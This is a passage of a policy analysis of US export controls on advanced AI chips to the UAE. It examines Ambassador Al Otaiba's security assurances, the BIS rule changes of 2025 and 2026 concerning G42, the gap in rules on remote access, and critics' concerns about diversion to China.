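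The first phase departed less from Biden's policy than these totals suggest. At Heim's ratio, 200 megawatts would power about 100,000 B200s. By BIS's measure, a B200 counts for a little over twice as much as an H100, so the phase would equal roughly 230,000 H100s, the unit the Diffusion Rule used for its limits. That would have fit within G42's allowance if BIS had made it a national validated end user, but the full campus would have exceeded the allowance many times over.

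### Al Otaiba's statement of 28 May

Two weeks after the visit, Al Otaiba published a statement on the partnership. The embassy's website carries two versions of it under the same title and date. In one, the "first mover" under the partnership is Stargate UAE, and the planned investment is a 1-gigawatt data centre. In the other, both are the 5-gigawatt UAE-US AI Campus. Both versions give 200 megawatts for 2026 and list the same six companies, so the second may suggest that all six had signed up to the entire campus. The passages on security are identical.

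Al Otaiba wrote that "approved UAE organizations" buying controlled American technology would follow extensive physical and cybersecurity rules under a Regulated Technology Environment. In the embassy's white paper of 2024 this was something that G42 had created to meet the terms of its export licences. The statement extended it to other Emirati buyers, but did not say who would approve them. It then made several more specific claims:

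- **Regular audits.** The statement does not say who would carry them out, how often, or whether anyone outside the two governments would see the results. An audit can check where the servers are and whether the operator keeps proper records of its customers. It is less likely to catch a customer who hides behind a front company.
- **Third-party validation.** This would be valuable, because G42's own word was the main evidence for many of its earlier assurances. But Al Otaiba named neither a validator nor the standard that it would apply.
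- **Active oversight by both governments.** The American half of this promise is the most credible, since BIS can attach conditions to a licence and withhold the next one if a buyer breaks them. Emirati oversight of G42 is a weaker check, because the UAE's national security adviser chairs the company.
- **The involvement of American companies.** Al Otaiba wrote that this "further ensures" that chips are "fully protected from diversion or unauthorized access". American operators do have a lot to lose if they break US law, which is why the 2024 licence put the main duties on Microsoft. They also earn money from the campus, and no security system can promise full protection.

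"This is nothing new", Al Otaiba added, pointing to the advanced American weapons that the UAE operates and to its civilian nuclear cooperation with the United States. Both are evidence that the UAE can keep to strict terms over many years. They are less useful as evidence about remote access to chips, because an inspector can find a missing fighter jet or a diverted fuel rod, but a prohibited customer can use a chip without anyone moving it.

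### The Fox News article and the "gold standard"

In June Al Otaiba made the case to a wider American audience in an article for Fox News. He wrote that "a handful of U.S. voices" had raised security concerns and that the UAE understood them. He answered by repeating the May passage on safeguards almost word for word. He also called the campus a hub for large American cloud companies and said the two governments had agreed on "a pathway" for the UAE to acquire advanced chips.

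As evidence, Al Otaiba's article cited the Executive Office for Control and Non-Proliferation, the Emirati body responsible for export controls, and named the F-16 fighter and the THAAD missile-defence system as examples of American technology that the UAE has. The office is relevant to smuggling because someone in the UAE has to stop servers from leaving the country, but Al Otaiba gave no examples of its enforcement work.

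He also pointed to GlobalFoundries, a chipmaker with Emirati backing that produces classified chips for the US military in New York and Vermont. This shows that Washington can accept Emirati money in a very sensitive business. But those factories are under American law, whereas the Abu Dhabi campus would put American technology under Emirati jurisdiction. He did not mention China, although critics mainly feared that China would gain access to the technology.

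On 23 July the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which called for exporting American AI to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance" and for stronger action against diversion, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). Al Otaiba welcomed the plan the same day in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on America's AI Action Plan* (2025), saying that the UAE was ready to "fast track" the partnership and that the two countries were setting a new "Gold Standard" for securing AI models, chips, data and access.

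Nuclear specialists already used that phrase for the 2009 agreement with the UAE. That agreement is public and binding, and in it the country clearly promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, the most dangerous nuclear technologies. The July statement, by comparison, is three paragraphs long and contains no rule that an outsider could check.

### How far the safeguards could be tested

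The abandoned Diffusion Rule disclosed more about security than Al Otaiba's three texts did. It set out in a public regulation what a validated end user had to do, and BIS would have published the names of approved companies. A critic could read those requirements and argue that they were too weak. In the summer of 2025, Al Otaiba was asking readers to accept safeguards such as audits and oversight without seeing the detailed rules.

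The terms were also not yet final. Al Otaiba had written of a "pathway" to the chips, and the agreement on annual numbers was preliminary. When the Commerce Department authorised exports in November 2025, Al Otaiba said the decision followed "sustained engagement between both governments".

Remote access was the largest gap in the law. BIS had held since 2009 that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). There was no general control on large-scale remote use by Chinese companies until the rule of November 2026. Until then, Al Otaiba's promise of full protection from unauthorised access depended mostly on licence conditions and private contracts that outsiders could not read.

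Adamson, writing a month before the agreement, doubted that the UAE would stay loyal to American technology. In February 2025 a delegation of 140 senior Emirati officials had gone to China to discuss investment, including in emerging technologies. The delegation included representatives of Mubadala, which owns part of G42, and of the national oil company, a customer of a G42 subsidiary. The visit is evidence that the UAE was keeping its options open, but not that it was passing chips to China. Adamson recommended regular reporting, vetting of staff, checks on customers and more money for BIS to enforce the terms. The New Lines Institute, which viewed the deal more favourably, proposed putting trackers on chips and adjusting future shipments according to the number of suspected diversions.

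Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior adviser on AI, replied that the Gulf partnerships came with "rigorous security guarantees" against diversion and unauthorised access, and would "lock-in the American tech stack in the region" (Combs). The public could not inspect the guarantees that he and Al Otaiba described.

### Computing power on Emirati soil

Even with perfect safeguards against China, the United States would still have to decide whether to place so much computing power in another country. Adamson put the power demand of all the world's AI data centres at about 21 gigawatts in the spring of 2025, so the planned campus would need nearly a quarter as much. She called advanced chips one of America's greatest sources of leverage and warned against giving them up too soon, particularly to an authoritarian state that had used technology to spy on its own citizens.

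The Diffusion Rule had addressed this directly by limiting where companies could place their AI computing. An American company would have needed about 14 gigawatts worldwide to place 1 gigawatt in the UAE under the 7 percent limit, assuming similar chips throughout. The May agreement replaced that fixed ratio with an Emirati promise to invest in American data centres as well. Al Otaiba did not say in his statement how large those would be, or whether they had to expand as the Abu Dhabi campus did.

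Supporters could answer that American companies would be among the campus's main users, and that refusing the UAE would eventually send its money to Huawei. The first point is important because American companies would then control much of the computing power. But the land, the electricity supply and the courts would still be Emirati. In a serious dispute, Washington could stop new shipments and technical support much more easily than it could recover chips already installed, so its influence would be greatest before most of the campus was built.

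## Chip approvals and licence-free status, November 2025 to late 2026

In November 2025, six months after President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the US government authorised G42 to buy advanced chips. According to the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, G42 and the Saudi company Humain could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell GB300 chips. Both had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements".

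That many chips would fill a data centre of about 100 megawatts, half the 200 megawatts due to open first at the Abu Dhabi campus. G42 had earlier sought 100,000 chips a year, according to *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), an analysis in Just Security, an American journal of national security law and policy.

The approval took six months partly because dropping the AI Diffusion Rule left the older licence requirement in place, and officials disagreed about using it. The Commerce Department reportedly withheld approval until the UAE fulfilled its investment pledges. The State Department hinted at concerns about sensitive technology, and members of Congress repeated intelligence warnings about the UAE's relationship with China. In October the administration approved Nvidia exports for a limited set of companies and reportedly left G42 out. A G42 spokesperson responded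 that the company had the protocols to house and own the most advanced chips safely (Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025)).

Al Otaiba wrote on 19 November that the authorisation reflected "the confidence that underpins our collaboration" in technology and national security. The delay suggests many in Washington did not share this confidence. He also said the campus was "on schedule" and repeated the phrase "Gold Standard", but did not mention the conditions on the sale.

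### Pax Silica and the first delivery

On 14 January 2026 the UAE joined Pax Silica, a US-led declaration on supply chains for AI, chips and critical minerals. Japan, South Korea, Britain and Israel are among the other members. In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the United Arab Emirates* (2026), Al Otaiba said the initiative would help protect innovation with "strong safeguards" and "shared standards", without naming any. Joining did not affect the UAE's licence requirements, which BIS left unchanged until July.

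Within weeks, Iran attacked the UAE. Al Otaiba wrote in *Letter from Ambassador Al Otaiba to the Business Community* (March 2026) that Iran had launched nearly 2,000 missiles and drones at the country in about three weeks, and that Emirati forces had intercepted more than 93 percent of them. Data centres in the UAE and Bahrain were among Iran's first targets.

Al Otaiba spoke about chips again on 8 May at the AI+ Expo in Washington. "The UAE is all in on American tech," he said. "We are not hedging. We are not diversifying away. We made a choice." He announced that the first batch of advanced chips had reached the UAE and that the campus's first 200 megawatts would come online "very soon" (*Ambassador Al Otaiba Delivers Remarks at SCSP AI+ Expo* (2026)). The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* identified the supplier as Nvidia, but neither Al Otaiba nor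 the newspaper gave the number of chips. Later in the speech, he compared the UAE's joining Pax Silica with its leaving OPEC, the oil producers' group, and called both choices.

Al Otaiba spoke openly about the war, saying that the UAE was reviewing its data centres and energy facilities and would "close the gaps that were exposed". He was less specific about security against misuse. He called the Regulated Technology Environment "rigorous and transparent, with active oversight by both governments". He had promised regular audits a year earlier but did not report the result of any.

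### "We made a choice"

This is plausible as a claim about the equipment in G42's data centres. Microsoft's staff had watched workers remove Huawei hardware, and American companies were helping to build the campus. In February 2026 Jacob Helberg, the US undersecretary of state for economic affairs, told Congress that to the best of his knowledge G42 had cut its ties to China. He added that the UAE government had taken "verifiable steps" to address American concerns about its Chinese connections "when they were presented", according to an article reposted by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange.

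Helberg's testimony suggests that the UAE responds when Washington raises a specific problem, but it does not show that the country has chosen the United States over China more generally. The state-owned telecoms company e& was still signing agreements with Huawei in 2024, and a large official delegation went to China three months before the campus agreement. The Washington Institute had advised the US government to use chip exports as leverage to limit buyers' ties with adversaries such as China. But when the UAE gained its new export status in July 2026, Just Security found "no visible concessions" on Emirati relations with China or Russia.

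The claim "We are not diversifying away" is also too strong. MGX, the Abu Dhabi AI fund, recently increased its commitment to a Paris data centre anchored by Mistral, the leading French AI company. Just Security interpreted this as a sign of interest in options outside both the American and Chinese systems. The investment does not help China, and a large fund would normally spread its money, but this is still a form of diversification.

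Al Otaiba did not name China in the May speech or in his statements of November, January and July. His claim is hard to test because he never specified which Chinese technology, investment or military cooperation the UAE had given up.

### The July rule

On 10 July 2026 BIS moved the UAE out of country groups D:3 and D:4, which cover chemical and biological weapons and missile technology, and into A:5. Countries in A:5 can normally receive advanced AI chips without a licence. But BIS still requires one for the UAE unless the final recipient and every end user are on a new list of approved organisations, set out in *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026).

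| Buyer in the UAE | Advanced AI chips | Other sensitive goods under the A:5 exception |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence | Eligible |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | No licence until 6 April 2027 | Not eligible |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No licence | Eligible |
| MGX | Licence needed; BIS intends to review applications favourably | Not eligible |
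| All others, including unlisted state-owned companies | Licence needed | Not eligible |

The exception in the last column, Strategic Trade Authorization, covers certain military items, satellites and industrial equipment. Sellers who use it must meet conditions and keep records. Some press reports described all these goods as licence-free for the UAE. Squire Patton Boggs corrected them, noting that BIS had widened access to exceptions for recipients it approves by name but had left the underlying controls in place.

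G42 and Core42 lose their approval on 6 April 2027 unless BIS extends it or they "become U.S. companies" first. BIS did not define that phrase, as the law firm Morgan Lewis notes in *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42. Even then, Sheikh Tahnoon might remain chairman and the servers might stay in Abu Dhabi, so how much control Washington gains will depend on how BIS defines the phrase.

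Other companies can ask to join the list. The commerce secretary must decide within 30 days, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The Departments of Defense and Energy, which normally review licence applications, have no stated role.

The rules on who uses a chip and for what still apply after approval. A seller still needs a licence if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. According to Covington, a seller may also need a licence if it has reason to know that a buyer will train an AI model for a Chinese company and that the model will be used for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Sellers may not proceed when they know of a violation, and Morgan Lewis notes that "knowing" includes being aware that a violation is highly probable.

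BIS gave mainly political and military reasons for the change. It cited the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner, which President Biden had granted in 2024, and its support for Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran. It also cited the UAE's commitment to prevent diversion and its renewed promise to match its data-centre expansion with investment in American AI infrastructure (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE*, 2026). Reuters also linked the decision to the UAE's growing role in Washington's Iran strategy (Freifeld, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, 2026).

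On diversion, BIS called the UAE a regional leader in trade controls and said it kept an export control officer there. It published no audit of G42 and no enforcement figures. The UAE's fighting alongside the United States against Iran is good evidence that the two countries share an interest in the Gulf, but it is weak evidence about who can log in to Emirati data centres.

### What Al Otaiba said about it

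In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba* (2026), issued the same day, Al Otaiba called the UAE "one of the most steadfast US allies" across six administrations. He cited the country's defence status, its purchases of American weapons and nuclear technology, and a US trade surplus of $23.8 billion. He expected the change to create opportunities for joint research, "deeper technology cooperation", trade and defence.

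Al Otaiba did not mention AI or chips, although the right to buy AI chips without a licence was among the most valuable and controversial parts of the decision. He may have left them out because the rule is broad and also covers drones, satellites and oil equipment, and the reasons he gave closely match those of BIS. But he had spent more than a year promising audits, validation and oversight, and when Washington removed the licence requirement he did not say whether those promises still stood.

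### The sale to G42 after July 2026

The server with eight H100s still falls under entries 3A090 and 4A090 of the control list, and it is going to a country where those entries require a licence. But G42 is now on the approved list, so the seller can ship the server without applying to BIS.

The seller must first confirm that G42 is the final recipient and that every end user is also on the list. The approval covers all subsidiaries of American companies, but for G42 the list names only G42 Cloud Technology and Core42. A sale to Khazna, G42's data-centre developer, would therefore need a licence. The seller must also look for signs that the server is going to a Chinese company or a prohibited military project.

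BIS has set no cap, so the same steps apply to an order of 60,000 H100s, enough to use up the UAE's quota under the Diffusion Rule. But BIS loses the chance to attach conditions to the sale, such as inspections and checks on cloud customers. If G42's approval lapses in April 2027, any further servers will need a licence again.

### What critics say Washington gave up

Critics object mainly to the loss of those conditions. Just Security argued that the limits on Chinese remote access had come from export licences and would disappear with them. The remaining end-use rules cover only some of that access, because a Chinese company training an ordinary commercial model is not necessarily working for military intelligence. The requirement that every end user be on the approved list probably doesn't help much either, since BIS had long held that its regulations did not cover providing computing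 power through the cloud.

Chris McGuire, who worked on chip export policy in Biden's White House, called the UAE a future "back door for China". He also argued that the sales would worsen the chip shortage, slow American AI development and create the first real rival to the United States as a computing hub (Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026)). The shortage argument applies even if G42's security is perfect. It is weaker for chips that American companies install in Abu Dhabi for their own use, because those companies still control the computing power.

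Saudi Arabia and Israel, also American partners, have a grievance because they did not receive the same treatment as the UAE. Just Security doubted that Washington could keep favouring the UAE over them. If Washington gives them similar terms, many more buyers will have access to chips without licences. Morgan Lewis expects the UAE rule to become the template.

### The stake in World Liberty Financial

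The most politically damaging objection is a possible conflict of interest. In January 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Sheikh Tahnoon had secretly bought into World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company linked to the Trump family. On 11 February, fifteen House Democrats asked the Commerce Department's acting inspector general to investigate whether the stake had influenced chip approvals.

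According to House Oversight Democrats (2026), Sheikh Tahnoon's firm Aryam agreed to pay $500 million for 49 percent of World Liberty Financial. About $187 million of the first $250 million went to Trump family entities and $31 million to entities affiliated with Steve Witkoff, the president's envoy. G42's chief executive and general counsel took two of the five board seats. MGX, which G42 partly owns, used World Liberty's digital currency for a $2 billion investment in the crypto exchange Binance.

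The lawmakers asked who had initiated and approved the licences, whether career officials had been free to object, and whether BIS had assessed the risks beforehand. These are the right questions, because the order of events proves a conflict of interest but doesn't prove that the licences were given in exchange for the investment. The investment preceded the May 2025 agreement, yet G42 still waited six months for a much smaller approval than it wanted. Strategic motives could also explain the policy, particularly after the war began. Administration officials say the July decision reflected the security partnership and the UAE's commitments against diversion, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why Sovereign Infrastructure Is Emerging as the Next Competitive Advantage*.

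Al Otaiba did not mention the stake in his January, May or July texts.

### G42's tracking system

The most substantial Emirati reply to the fear of remote access is the "Common Operating Picture", a system G42 is piloting that would let American officials see how the company uses its US chips. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* says the system uses cryptography to track every workload and every "token" (the small unit of text that a language model processes), and checks in real time that only authorised users have access. Helberg told Congress that the system could give policymakers "total transparency and assurance" about G42's clusters.

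The framework goes further than counting servers and addresses the right problem. If it works, an American official could notice an unexplained surge in use without visiting Abu Dhabi. But even a complete record of activity would not identify the person behind a front company, and G42 would supply much of the data about its own conduct. Helberg described the framework as voluntary, so G42 could presumably limit or end it without breaking an export rule, unless the US government makes it a condition of G42's approval after April 2027.

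In July, Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, also called critics' commentary on the new status "inaccurate" and maintained that the status would strengthen AI security (Combs (2026), in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). He has a point about reports that the UAE as a whole no longer needs licences, but the criticism of lost licence conditions is harder to dismiss because it concerns G42 and Core42 themselves.

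### The October letter and the campus

On 19 October 2026 Al Otaiba wrote to the US-UAE Business Council, a group that promotes trade between the two countries (*Letter from Ambassador Al Otaiba to the Business Community* (October 2026)). He said the UAE's $1.4 trillion investment plan was ahead of its first-year targets and put spending and investment so far in the hundreds of billions of dollars. EconoTimes (2026), a financial news site, noted that he did not disclose the targets and that the projects he listed did not show how he had reached the total.

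Al Otaiba acknowledged that the war and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz had strained the economy, but said investment was continuing. He again cited the 2009 nuclear agreement as a precedent for sharing sensitive technology. EconoTimes did not report any mention of China in the letter. That month he also said the partnership with the United States was "stronger and more determined than ever" (Combs, 2026, *UAE is powering along with US technology co-operation, Yousef Al Otaiba says*).

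Progress on the campus is harder to assess. In June the embassy forecast that 500 megawatts would be online by the end of 2026. In October, five months after Al Otaiba had said the first 200 megawatts would arrive "very soon", the embassy's website still described the campus as under construction, with those 200 megawatts due in 2026. Satellite images show that work on Stargate UAE has continued during the war, according to an article in Just Security, but the fighting has disrupted ports and raised insurance costs. The article estimated that a six-month delay, war insurance and a 10 percent increase in construction costs, excluding computing equipment, would probably make a data centre in the UAE less profitable than one in the United States.

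The number of chips delivered is also unclear. Before the July rule, G42 had received only the "first batch" that Al Otaiba announced in May. G42 can now order more without a licence, but it has to compete for scarce chips and needs finished buildings to put them in.

### The November rule and the new Congress

On 19 November 2026 BIS began requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule probably applies in the UAE, because BIS said in July that approved buyers must still obey controls based on end use and end users. If BIS treats the new requirement as one of those controls, G42 would need a licence to serve Chinese customers on that scale. This would close much of the gap that critics identified in July, although BIS would still have to find out who the customers were.

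In July BIS relied on the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement to keep control of the most powerful chips going to unlisted Emirati buyers. Most of that rule is now gone, so a seller to such a buyer has to check what replaced it.

Congress may examine the arrangement more closely after Democrats, who won both houses in the November elections, take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale expects hearings and subpoenas on AI (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026). The lawmakers who requested the World Liberty Financial investigation include the senior Democrats on the House Intelligence, Armed Services and Oversight committees, who are in line to chair those committees when G42's approval comes up for renewal in April.
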